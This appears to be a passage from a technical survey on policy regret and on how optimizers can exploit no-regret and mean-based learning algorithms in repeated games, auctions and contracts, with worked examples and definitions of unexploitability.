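In the three-move case, the learner chooses 0 or 1 in each round. It earns 1/2 if it has just played 1 three times in a row, 1 if it plays 0 after two 1s, and nothing otherwise. Always playing 1 earns about T/2 over T rounds. But in almost every round, switching to 0 for just that round would have earned 1 instead of 1/2, so external regret is also about T/2.

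Switching to 0 earns a payoff only once, because the learner must then play 1 twice with no payoff before it can earn again. For k ≥ 2, a run of k ones followed by a zero earns k/2 over k + 1 rounds, which is less than 1/2 per round. To come within o(T) of the payoff from always playing 1, the learner can play 0 in only o(T) rounds, and its external regret is then linear in T.

A learner that repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0 in this game has no external regret and earns T/3. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues assume in their proof that a learner with low external regret earns almost nothing, which isn't quite right. Their theorem still holds because this learner earns T/6 less than T/2.

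Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue, however, that few real opponents would behave like this, since most are trying to earn something for themselves. They model such an opponent as a second player who also runs a no-regret algorithm. The algorithm must be stable, meaning that changing the last m moves in its input would change its choices only slightly. If both players use algorithms of this kind, both have low policy regret, because the opponent hardly reacts to the last m moves, and so replaying the game against its reactions gives almost the same result as replaying it against its recorded moves. For multiplicative weights with a learning rate of order 1/√T, they bound each player's policy regret by a constant times m√T.

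In this setting, low external regret implies low policy regret, but the converse doesn't hold. The result depends on stability as well as self-interest. Tit-for-tat can be in a player's own interest, since two players who use it are in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, but it isn't stable because a single changed move can reverse its reply.

The result also relies on a narrow definition of policy regret, which replaces only the learner's last m moves before each round and keeps the earlier history. Suppose both players run multiplicative weights in the Up/Down game and settle on Up and Left, earning about 1 each per round. If Down replaces only the row player's last m moves, the column player's long experience of Up still leads it to play Left. Down then earns almost nothing, so the row player's regret under the narrow definition is close to zero. But if Down replaces all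 of the row player's past moves, the column player learns to play Right, Down earns about 2 per round, and the row player's policy regret is about T.

### Opponents who would have planned differently

Policy regret replaces the whole history but keeps the opponent's strategy fixed. An optimizer who knows the learner's algorithm, however, would change strategy if the algorithm changed. In the Up/Down game, the stubborn player earns 1 per round from an optimizer who knows its rule. Against the fixed mixture that the optimizer used on multiplicative weights, the stubborn player would earn 0.49, less than the 0.51 that multiplicative weights earned.

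This effect can be included by letting the opponent respond to the learner's policy and not just to its moves. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) does this for games with a changing state that the players only partly observe. The opponent's policy depends on the learner's last m policies, and each reference policy earns what it would get against the response it would bring about after m repetitions. In the Up/Down game, if the learner's whole algorithm is treated as its policy, its shortfall against the stubborn player is 0.49 per round.

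*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers an opponent who sees the learner's current policy in a zero-sum game and picks the most damaging reply. The best reference policy against this opponent is the learner's equilibrium strategy, which earns the equilibrium payoff in every round. In each round, the learner falls short of that payoff by the exploitability of its current strategy, so its policy regret is the sum of those exploitabilities. Policy regret against this opponent could therefore be measured by testing the exploitability of a series of checkpoints.

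### Why no learner can match every reference agent

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. A variant of their argument needs only two opponents and two reference agents.

The learner can play a or b. Against the first opponent, it receives a reward of 1 in every round, including the first, if it opens with a, and nothing otherwise. The second opponent does the same for b. Let p be the probability that the learner opens with a. Over T rounds against the first opponent, the learner's expected total reward is pT, while an agent that always plays a gets T, so the shortfall is (1 − p)T. Against the second opponent, the learner expects (1 − p)T, while an agent that always plays b gets T, so the shortfall is pT. Since either p or 1 − p is at least one half, every learner falls short of one of the two agents by at least T/2.

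Only the learner's first move matters, and it makes that move before observing anything, so no learning rule can help. Its external regret is still at most 1, because its later moves make no difference. With k actions and k such opponents, the worst shortfall is at least (1 − 1/k)T.

These opponents are artificial, but *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with partners willing to cooperate. The learner's payoffs are as follows:

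| Learner's action | Partner plays b1 | Partner plays b2 | Partner plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays b1 until the learner first plays a2, then plays b3 forever. Another plays b2 until the learner first plays a1, then also plays b3 forever. The learner could earn 2 per round with either partner if it knew which action to stick to. Since it doesn't know, the best it can do is choose an action by coin toss and stick to it, which earns 1.5 on average. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that a real partner might similarly fall back on a safe strategy when the other player doesn't behave as expected.

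Policy regret can grow linearly even without a trap in the first round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari also describe an opponent tailored to EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm. In each round, this opponent sets the loss for each action to the probability that EXP3 would play it. EXP3 shifts away from actions with high losses, which raises the losses of the others, until it plays all k actions equally often and loses 1/k per round. A player who stuck to one action would lose less and less per round, because EXP3, given that player's history, would come to avoid that action.

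### Opponents with bounded memory

The first-move trap works because the opponent has unlimited memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore consider opponents whose behaviour depends only on the learner's current move and its previous m moves. Tit-for-tat and an opponent that charges the learner a fee for switching actions are both examples with m = 1.

Against such opponents, they convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret by making it play in blocks. The method works like this:

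1. The learner divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, the bandit algorithm chooses an action, and the learner plays it for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, the learner gives the algorithm a single number, its average payoff over the block, and the algorithm updates as if one round had passed.

After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent can remember only the learner's current action, so it behaves as if the learner had always played it. The learner's average payoff over the block is therefore close to what a reference agent that always plays that action would earn.

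Suppose a learner plays against tit-for-tat in blocks of 100 rounds, choosing one action for each block. A block of cooperation averages 3 per round if the previous block was also cooperation and 2.97 if it was defection. A block of defection averages 1.04 after cooperation and 1 after defection. Cooperation scores almost three times as much, so the algorithm learns to cooperate. If it instead updated after every round on what each action would have scored against the opponent's recorded move, it would learn to defect.

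If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret of the block version is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, multiplied by τ because each of its rounds now lasts that long. The second accounts for the m rounds at the start of each block in which the opponent still remembers the previous block. The last covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer blocks shrink the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn.

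If R(J) = √J, T is a million and m is 1, blocks of 100 rounds give a bound of 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. If the opponent remembers 50 moves, the same blocks give a nearly useless bound of 510,100, but blocks of 2,000 rounds reduce it to about 72,000. The learner can get sublinear policy regret without knowing m, though knowing it helps in choosing the block length.

For a fixed m, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). This is worse than the √T external regret that a bandit algorithm can achieve. The gap comes from the problem rather than the method, since Arora, Dinitz and colleagues cite a matching lower bound that Dekel and others proved in 2014 for bandit learners who are penalized for switching actions.

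Bounded memory is a strong assumption in a repeated game. An opponent that runs multiplicative weights violates it, because its choices depend on the whole record of play. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues add that an early deviation can have lasting effects even if every player has a short memory. For example, a player that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round needs to remember only that round. But because its own move is part of that round, it will defect forever once the other player has defected.

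Their alternative, Repeated Policy Regret, allows opponents to react to the whole history of play and uses stronger reference agents, which can also react to the history and change their strategies over time. Constant actions are a poor standard against an opponent who rewards alternation, for example, because alternating earns more than repeating any one action. But this regret also grows linearly in the worst case. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that keeping it sublinear requires limits on how much the reference strategy changes and on how much both it and the opponents depend on the past.

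### Partners who keep adapting

Assuming that the learner can test any reference agent in a reasonable time is weaker than assuming bounded memory. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner flexible if, after any history, the reference agent's average payoff settles near its long-run level within a period that doesn't depend on that history. A learner can then try each reference agent for long enough to find the best, and algorithms that do this have existed since 2003.

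Fictitious play, like many ordinary learning rules, isn't flexible. Suppose a partner with the same payoffs as the learner uses it in the game from the table above, and the learner has played a1 for 1,000 rounds. If the learner now switches to a2, the partner keeps playing b1 for about another 1,000 rounds. The learner earns nothing in those rounds and 2 in every round after them, so a trial of 500 rounds would make a2 look worthless.

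Loftin and Oliehoek therefore try a still weaker condition, which they call open-endedness. It requires only that each reference agent's long-run average payoff be the same after every history, however long it takes to reach that average. Like other conditions that require the environment to be recoverable, it rules out permanent punishment. In fully cooperative games, it allows fictitious play when the reference agents play constant actions.

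Even so, no learner can match the best reference agent against every open-ended partner. The proof uses a game in which each player has N actions and the learner gets 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Each reference agent repeats one action. The partner knows the learner's algorithm, and the construction depends on whether that algorithm ever settles on an action.

If the learner never settles on one action, the partner chooses at random until the learner has repeated an action for a set number of rounds, and then starts to match it. The partner can set this number high enough that the learner almost always switches too soon and earns about 1/N per round. Any agent that repeated an action forever would eventually earn 1 per round.

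If the algorithm does settle, the partner chooses at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner matches only the action the learner was least likely to settle on, and only when the learner played it in the previous round. An agent that always played that action would earn 1 per round in the long run, while the learner earns at most about 2/N on average.

An algorithm might settle with some probability and otherwise keep switching. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two cases to show that, for any algorithm, some partner causes a shortfall of at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² per round. This bound is 0.32 with ten actions (N = 10) and approaches one half as N grows.

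A more forgiving standard compares the learner's earnings with what a reference agent could earn starting from the worst possible history. In the game with the table above, this lowers the standard from 2 to 1, because in the worst history the partner has already switched to b3. The coin-tossing learner then has no regret. But the standard is no lower against open-ended partners, because a reference agent earns the same against them in the long run after every history.

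The partners in the proof would be unusual in a cooperative task. If they share the learner's payoffs, they forgo their own payoffs for most of the game. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest limiting the guarantee to partners who adapt rationally toward the shared goal, but their theorem does not show whether any learner could meet this narrower guarantee.

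## What no-regret learning prevents and what it allows

No learner can match every reference agent, but many can keep their external regret at o(T) against any opponent. How much an optimizer can still earn from such a learner depends on the game. Deng and colleagues prove the main results, the simplest of which covers zero-sum games.

### Constant-sum games

In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs in every cell add up to the same number C. Zero-sum games are the case C = 0. Let x̄ be the optimizer's average strategy, meaning the share of the T rounds in which it played each action. Against the optimizer's actual moves, a single action b would have earned the learner T·u_L(x̄, b) in total, whatever order the moves came in. A no-regret learner therefore earns at least

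T · (max over b of u_L(x̄, b)) − o(T).

The optimizer gets the rest of the CT units, which is at most

T · (min over b of u_O(x̄, b)) + o(T).

That minimum is the payoff x̄ would guarantee the optimizer in a single round, so it can't exceed the value of the game, v. The optimizer therefore earns at most vT + o(T), regardless of how it orders its moves.

Fictitious play lost every round of matching pennies to an alternating opponent because it isn't a no-regret rule. A multiplicative-weights learner with η = 0.1 loses only about 0.05 per round to the same opponent, and even less with a smaller η.

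### Getting close to the Stackelberg value

The Up/Down game has already shown how an optimizer can get close to its Stackelberg value V by shifting the best commitment slightly to break a tie. Deng and colleagues use the same idea against any no-regret learner in a general-sum game:

1. Let α be the best commitment and b the reply that the optimizer wants.
2. Find another strategy α′ against which b beats every other action by at least some κ > 0.
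3. In every round, play the mixture (1 − δ)α + δα′, where δ is small.

Since b is a best response to α, it gives the learner a payoff at least δκ higher than any other action against the mixture. Each round in which the learner plays another action therefore adds at least δκ to its regret. Total regret is o(T), so the number of such rounds is also o(T). The optimizer therefore earns at least (V − ε)T − o(T), where ε = δ(V − u_O(α′, b)).

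In the Up/Down game, α′ can be Down, which makes Right better than Left by κ = 1. Setting δ = 0.02 then gives the familiar mixture in which Up has probability 0.49.

A suitable α′ exists only if b is not weakly dominated. Suppose the learner also has a weakly dominated action, Middle, which gives the learner 0.5 and the optimizer 10 in both rows. The Stackelberg value is then 10, because Middle ties for best when the optimizer plays half Up and half Down. A learner that never plays Middle can still be no-regret. The payoffs of Left and Right add up to 1 in every round, so over T rounds the better of the two would earn at least T/2, which is what Middle would earn. The optimizer can't get close to 10 against such a learner.

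The optimizer also has to know the learner's payoffs or be able to estimate them. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in those payoffs. Whatever strategy the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner keeps the optimizer's payoff below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games, by a constant amount per round. The learner can make some misleading moves and still have o(T) regret. But if the optimizer can estimate the learner's payoffs well enough in o(T) rounds, it can then commit to a mixed strategy with a safety margin and get its Stackelberg value. The paper shows how to do this for certain learners whose update rule the optimizer knows.

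### Why two actions protect the learner

If the learner has only two actions, the Stackelberg value is also an upper bound on what the optimizer can earn. In the original Up/Down game, always playing Right differs from what the learner did only in the rounds when the learner played Left. If the learner has little regret about not always playing Right, then Left must have earned at least about as much in those rounds as Right would have. Left was therefore close to a best response to the optimizer's average strategy in those rounds. By the same argument, Right was close to a best response to the optimizer's average strategy in the rounds when the learner played Right.

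Each group of rounds is then like the optimizer committing to a strategy and the learner best-responding to it. The optimizer can't earn more than V per round from any commitment, so its total is at most VT + o(T). In the Up/Down game, an optimizer can't average more than 2.5 in the long run, even if it keeps changing its strategy.

With three actions, always playing Right would change the learner's action in both the Left rounds and the Middle rounds, so a loss in one group can cancel a gain in the other.

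### Mean-based learners

Many common algorithms have a weakness of exactly this kind because they judge each action by its total score. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, gave this class of algorithms its name and definition. As before, let S_t(b) be the total that action b would have earned before round t. A learner is γ-mean-based if it plays b with probability at most γ in every round in which

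S_t(b) < S_t(b′) − γT

for some other action b′. It is mean-based if this holds for some γ that shrinks to zero as T grows.

Multiplicative weights is mean-based because an action's weight falls exponentially as its score falls behind. With T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, an action that is 500 points behind gets a probability of at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. Braverman and colleagues show that EXP3 and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader are also mean-based. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader adds random noise to the scores and plays the action with the highest noisy score. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, add UCB, described below, and ε-greedy, which plays the leading action except for occasional random trials.

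A mean-based learner isn't necessarily no-regret. Fictitious play is mean-based because it always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far, but its regret in matching pennies can be T over T rounds.

### A game with three actions

Deng and colleagues use the following game to show that an optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first, and γ is the learner's mean-based parameter.

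| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, √γ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the optimizer a positive average payoff. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

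Against a mean-based learner, the optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second half. Suppose √γ is 0.1 and T is 10,000. The learner's scores are then as follows:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | The optimizer switches to Bottom; Left still leads |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | Right takes the lead |
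| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | The game ends as Mid catches up |

If the learner always follows the leader, the optimizer earns 0 in each of the first 5,500 rounds and 2 in each of the last 4,500, for a total of 9,000.

A real mean-based learner need not follow the leader exactly. It may still play Right until Left is ahead by γT, and the optimizer loses 2 in each round that it does. Left gains √γ per round in the first half, so building that lead takes √γ·T rounds. The payoff √γ is small enough that Left's lead disappears quickly after the switch, but large enough compared with γ that Left can build a clear lead before it. As T grows, γ shrinks, both delays become negligible relative to T, and the optimizer's total is T − o(T). If the payoff were fixed at 0.1, the optimizer would get 0.9T − o(T) from the same plan.

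The learner earns 500 in the first half, loses it in the next 500 rounds, and gets nothing after that. Its total is 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, so the learner has no external regret. Yet Mid would have earned it 4,500 in the 4,500 rounds in which it played Right. External regret does not count this missed gain because always playing Mid would also have lost 5,000 in the first half. A no-swap-regret learner would not have played Right in so many rounds where Mid was better.

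The same idea works in other games. A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on its scores, so Deng and colleagues treat those scores as a position in space, with one coordinate per action. Each move by the optimizer shifts this position, and the region containing the new position determines the learner's reply. The optimizer's best plan is the most profitable path through these regions.

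Brown and colleagues ask how much an optimizer could earn against a no-regret learner, whether or not the learner is mean-based. In the long run, the no-regret condition only restricts how often each pair of actions occurs. Under those frequencies, the learner's average payoff must be at least what it would have earned by always playing any single action. A linear program gives the optimizer's highest average payoff under this restriction. In the three-action game, with 0.1 in place of √γ, that payoff is about 1.05 per round.

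A no-regret learner can give away that much, but Brown and colleagues had to design one specially. It follows a schedule agreed with the optimizer and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the optimizer breaks the agreement. They also describe games in which no optimizer can get this maximum from a mean-based learner.

### Selling to a learning buyer

The auction that Braverman and colleagues study predates the three-action game and harms the learner more. A seller offers one item in each round, and the buyer's value for it varies randomly from round to round. The buyer learns separately how to bid at each possible value.

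In one example, the buyer's value for the item is 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, so it averages 1/2. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 1/4 per round. The seller could instead let the buyer bid either 0, which gets nothing, or 1, which gets the item. The item is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half.

| Buyer's value | Gain from bidding 1 while the item is free | Gain from bidding 1 when it costs 1 | Keeps bidding 1 until round |
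|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 2T/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | T |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | T |

A mean-based buyer keeps overpaying until its losses cancel out its gains from the free period. It buys in every round between T/2 and 2T/3, which earns the seller T/6, and in half the rounds after that, which earns another T/6. The seller's total is T/3, compared with T/4 from a fixed price.

By adding more possible bids, each with its own timed free and overpriced periods, the seller can take almost all of the buyer's expected value, or nearly T/2 in the example. The same auction works for any distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know how much the buyer is likely to value the item. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

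The trick works only if the buyer bids more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that never does so is safer, but the seller can still profit by gradually lowering the minimum bid. In the example, this earns 7T/24, which is more than T/4. The difference can be much larger. For one family of distributions with maximum value H, a fixed price earns 1 per round and a falling minimum bid earns on the order of ln ln H, while the item is worth ln H to the buyer on average.

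Braverman and colleagues also construct a no-regret buyer that is immune to these tactics. In the example, a buyer with value 1/2 would have done better to copy its behavior at value 1/4 and stop bidding at round 2T/3. It would then have kept two thirds of its gains from the free period. The improved algorithm keeps regret low relative to both this kind of copying and each fixed bid, so the seller can't do better in the long run than to charge the best fixed price.

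Some auctions protect even a mean-based learner. Rubinstein and Zhao consider an optimizer bidding against the learner in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the learner's value is fixed and publicly known, the optimizer can't average more than its Stackelberg value, no matter how many different bids the learner can choose from. If the value is private and changes from round to round, the optimizer can earn much more in some cases.

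### Planted rewards

UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is, like EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm. In round t, it plays the action with the highest index,

average reward so far + c·√(ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has played that action and c sets how much it explores. The second term is a bonus for actions that it has rarely tried. UCB has low regret when each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution. But it chooses a predictable action in every round, so it can't be no-regret against an opponent who controls the rewards.

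Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, describe a two-phase attack on UCB. The optimizer first makes one action pay well, then switches to a strategy that exploits the learner's attachment to that action. They test it on the following game, where the optimizer's payoff again comes first:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Trap | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

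After about 1,000 rounds of Bait, the learner kept choosing First through about 3,500 rounds of Trap, although Second would have given it a higher payoff. The optimizer then went back to its best commitment and finished with 150,188 units over 200,000 rounds. An optimizer that used that commitment throughout earned 95,009 units.

Even this gain is below the Stackelberg value. The best commitment is to play Trap with probability 10/11, which earns 181,818 over 200,000 rounds if the learner breaks ties in the optimizer's favor. The comparison optimizer did badly, presumably because the learner was indifferent and chose First only about half the time. Relative to the Stackelberg value, the optimizer loses 10/11 in each round of Bait and gains only 1/11 in each successful round of Trap. To beat that value, the attack needed more than ten rounds of Trap for every round of Bait, but it got about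 three and a half.

A better-timed attack beats the Stackelberg value. Since UCB is predictable, the optimizer can play Trap whenever the learner is about to choose First, and Bait whenever it is about to choose Second. First then always yields the learner 0.45, and Second yields nothing. With c = 0.2, as in the test, the learner tries Second only three times in 200,000 rounds, and the optimizer earns about 199,997. The learner gets 0.45 per round, but would have received almost 0.55 by always choosing Second against the same moves.

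Kocabay and colleagues suggest that a learner could defend itself by watching for sudden drops in reward. In their test, a learner that did this escaped the two-phase attack after three rounds. But the better-timed attack causes no drop. Choosing at random when to explore would be a better defence, because the optimizer couldn't tell when to play Bait. The two-phase attack isn't profitable in general. In randomly generated games with ten actions per player, it earned the optimizer 2,107 over 20,000 rounds, compared with 9,897 from simple commitment.

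### When being manipulable pays

The optimizer's surplus in the three-action game doesn't leave the learner worse off. The learner finishes with 0, the same payoff it gets from Right if the optimizer commits to playing Top and Bottom with equal probability. Braverman and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether a buyer could benefit from using an exploitable algorithm. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen in employment-like contracts.

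In their model, a principal hires an agent for a project that is worth 1 if it succeeds. The principal can't observe the agent's effort, so it offers a share of the reward. The agent chooses among three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 per round. Against a mean-based agent, the principal can do better by offering slightly more than 2/3 for each success in the first half of the game and nothing in the second. The agent makes a full effort in the first half and gains about 1/6 per round. Once payments stop, full effort soon no longer has the highest cumulative payoff, but moderate effort stays ahead of no effort until the very end. The principal therefore gets an average of half a success per round for free in the second half, which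 raises its average over the whole game to 5/12 per round. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that a contract of this form is best for the principal whenever the principal pays the agent a simple share of the reward.

In that example, the agent's early gains and later losses roughly cancel out. With different numbers, both sides can end up better off. Suppose the project succeeds with probability 0.5 if the agent makes no effort, 0.8 with moderate effort at a cost of 0.12, and 1 with full effort at a cost of 0.24.

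| Average payoff per round | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| No payment, the best fixed contract | 0.50 | 0 |
| A share of 0.6 for two thirds of the rounds, then nothing | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The principal is willing to pay for full effort here only because the agent will keep making a moderate effort for a while after the payments stop. If the principal couldn't manipulate the agent this way, it would have no reason to pay anything. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that both sides gain in a set of contract problems with positive measure, so a problem drawn at random has some chance of being in it. They also prove that the gains can be arbitrarily large relative to the best fixed contract.

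The agent in this example is therefore better off using a mean-based algorithm than a no-swap-regret one, because a principal facing a no-swap-regret agent would offer the best fixed contract. The mean-based agent's swap regret would still include the loss from unpaid effort, because swap regret is calculated with the principal's offers held fixed. In the auction, however, being manipulable only hurts the learner, because the seller can take everything.

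Both kinds of manipulation depend on knowing when the game will end. In the three-action game, if play continued past round 10,000, Mid would take the lead and the optimizer would start losing 2 per round. For contracts, Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the principal's guaranteed advantage over the best fixed contract shrinks toward zero as the range of possible end dates widens.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

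An optimizer can profit from a no-regret learner without planning its moves round by round, by using a no-regret learner of its own and giving it false payoffs. Kolumbus and Nisan, in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who delegate a repeated game to learning agents. Each user reports to an agent what the outcomes are worth, and the agents then play each other. This creates a second game between the users, in which the moves are these reports.

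The Up/Down game shows why a user might lie. If both users are truthful, their agents settle on Up and Left, and both users get 1. But if the row user claims that Down is worth 10 against Left, when it is really worth 0, the only equilibrium of the reported game has the row agent playing Up half the time and the column agent playing Left a tenth of the time. In a game like this, the average play of any two no-regret agents approaches the equilibrium, as Kolumbus and Nisan explain. The row user's true payoff is then 2.3 per round, and the column user's falls to 0.5. A bigger lie brings the row user's payoff closer to the Stackelberg value of 2.5.

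The lie works because it gets the row agent to play a mixture that an agent given the true payoffs would abandon. The row agent has a large regret when measured by its user's true payoffs, since always playing Up against the column agent's actual moves would have earned 2.8 per round. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant action always has a reason to misreport if its Stackelberg payoff is higher than its equilibrium payoff and it can misreport enough of its payoffs.

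The outcome when both users misreport depends on the game. The table gives the first user's payoff in three of the paper's examples. In the last column, neither user can gain noticeably by changing its report.

| Game | Both truthful | Only the first user misreports | Both misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user has a dominant action | 2 | close to 3.5 | close to 3 |
| Two firms choosing how much to produce | 1/36 | 1/32 | 1/50 |
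| Variant of matching pennies | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

In the first game, both users end up better off than if they had told the truth. The firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Each understates its costs so that its agent will produce more and the rival's agent will cut back, but when both do this, they produce too much and earn less. In the matching-pennies variant, the effects of the two lies cancel out.

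Kolumbus and Nisan find a similar reversal in auctions where users report an item's value to learning agents that bid for them. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a person bidding directly does best to bid what the item is worth to them, but users of learning agents can gain by misreporting that value. In a first-price auction, a person bidding directly should bid less than the item is worth to them, but users do best to report the value truthfully to their agents.

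## When unexploitability in the limit is well-defined

The guarantees described so far mostly concern long play, so one might call a learner unexploitable in the limit if the optimizer's average surplus per round tends to zero as the game gets longer. In matching pennies, with the value of the game as the benchmark, a player who flips a fair coin every round is unexploitable in this sense, but fictitious play is not.

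The test should require only that the average surplus end up at or below zero, because an opponent who plays badly may earn less than the benchmark forever through no fault of the learner. The other difficulties with the test are harder to resolve.

### Averages that never settle

Suppose a learner in matching pennies flips a fair coin in the first round, shows heads in the next two, flips again for four rounds, shows heads for eight, and so on, doubling the phase length each time. An optimizer who always shows tails expects to earn 0 per round while the learner flips and wins 1 per round while the learner shows heads.

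| After round | Optimizer's expected total | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 31 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 63 | 42 | 0.67 |
| 127 | 42 | 0.33 |

Each phase is longer than all the earlier ones together, so the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 and has no limit.

Two numbers describe the long-run behavior of such a sequence. The upper limit, or limsup, is the lowest level that the average eventually stays below, to within any margin, however small. The lower limit, or liminf, is the highest level that the average eventually stays above, in the same sense. Here they are 2/3 and 1/3. If payoffs are bounded, both limits exist, and the average converges exactly when they are equal.

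A cautious definition should use the upper limit of the optimizer's surplus. Suppose each phase lasts k times as long as all the earlier phases together, where k is the number of the phase. The average then approaches 0 at the end of some phases and 1 at the end of others. The lower limit is 0, so a definition based on it would count a learner as unexploitable even if it repeatedly reaches points where it has lost nearly every round so far. For the learner's own payoff, the cautious choice is the lower limit, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use to define what a learning algorithm earns in the long run.

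### One opponent at a time, or the best opponent at each horizon

Even with the upper limit, a definition can fail if it considers opponents one at a time. Suppose a learner in matching pennies flips a fair coin for as long as the opponent shows heads. When the opponent first shows tails, after n rounds of heads, the learner shows heads for the next n rounds and then goes back to flipping a coin forever. The opponent chooses n, and can win n rounds in a row by continuing to show tails.

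The table gives the average payoff per round of three opponents who do this.

| Length of signal (n) | After 101 rounds | After 1,001 rounds | After 10,001 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.495 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Every row eventually falls toward 0, because an opponent who signals for n rounds never wins more than n units in expectation. Drawing n at random doesn't help the opponent, since the expected average winnings per round still approach 0. Yet at each horizon some opponent wins about half the rounds, with different opponents doing so at longer horizons.

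Write s_T(σ) for the average surplus of an opponent who uses strategy σ for T rounds. There are then two conditions one might impose:

for every σ, limsup over T of s_T(σ) ≤ 0;

limsup over T of (max over σ of s_T(σ)) ≤ 0.

The learner meets the first condition but fails the second, where its upper limit is 1/2. An optimizer who knows the learner's rule and the length of the game will pick the strategy that suits that length, so only the second condition protects against such an optimizer. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) uses this safer order in its definitions. It requires regret to be o(T) uniformly over all opponent policies, and compares the best changing strategy with the best fixed one separately at each horizon.

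The term "no-regret" needs the same care. Suppose the learner runs a no-regret algorithm instead of flipping a coin, and a signal of n rounds now makes it show heads for the next 2n rounds. Against any one opponent, that stretch adds at most a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so its regret is still o(T). But if an opponent shows tails throughout the stretch, the learner's regret is about 2n after 3n + 1 rounds, or two thirds of the rounds played. The usual definition excludes this learner because it requires a single bound for all opponents.

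The coin-flipping example depends on the learner being exploitable only once. If the learner accepted a new signal after each losing stretch, a single opponent could send longer and longer signals. That opponent's average would rise to nearly 1/2 by the end of each stretch and fall toward 0 during the next signal, so the learner would also count as exploitable under the first condition, but only if that condition uses the upper limit.

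### Menus of outcomes

A learning algorithm may change with the length of the game. For example, multiplicative weights usually has a learning rate proportional to 1/√T in a game of T rounds, so the algorithm for 1,000 rounds differs from the first 1,000 rounds of the algorithm for 10,000. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore treat a learning algorithm A as a family with one member, Aᵀ, for each horizon T. They ask which outcomes an optimizer can bring about at each horizon, and whether the set of these outcomes converges as T grows.

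By an outcome they mean the share of the game that the players spend on each pair of actions. In symbols it is

φ = (1/T) Σ_t x_t ⊗ y_t,

where x_t ⊗ y_t is the table of probabilities for all pairs of actions when the two players choose independently in round t. The order of play drops out, but φ is still enough to compute either player's average payoff. It also holds more than the players' separate frequencies. In the Up/Down game, suppose both players choose each of their actions half the time. If they choose independently, each cell gets a quarter of the rounds and the learner averages 0.5. If they alternate between Up, Left and Down, Right, those two cells get half the rounds each and the learner averages 1.

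The menu of Aᵀ is the set of all average outcomes that an optimizer can produce against Aᵀ with some sequence of moves, together with all mixtures of those outcomes. The optimizer can achieve any such mixture in expectation by choosing at random among sequences of moves.

The paper's appendix illustrates the idea with some small menus, which carry over to matching pennies. If the learner flips a fair coin each round, the optimizer controls only how often it shows heads itself, so the menu is a line segment, and every outcome on it gives the optimizer a payoff of 0. A learner who alternates between heads and tails has the same long-run frequencies, but the optimizer can treat odd and even rounds separately. The menu in the limit then contains every outcome in which the learner shows heads half the time, including the one in which the coins never match.

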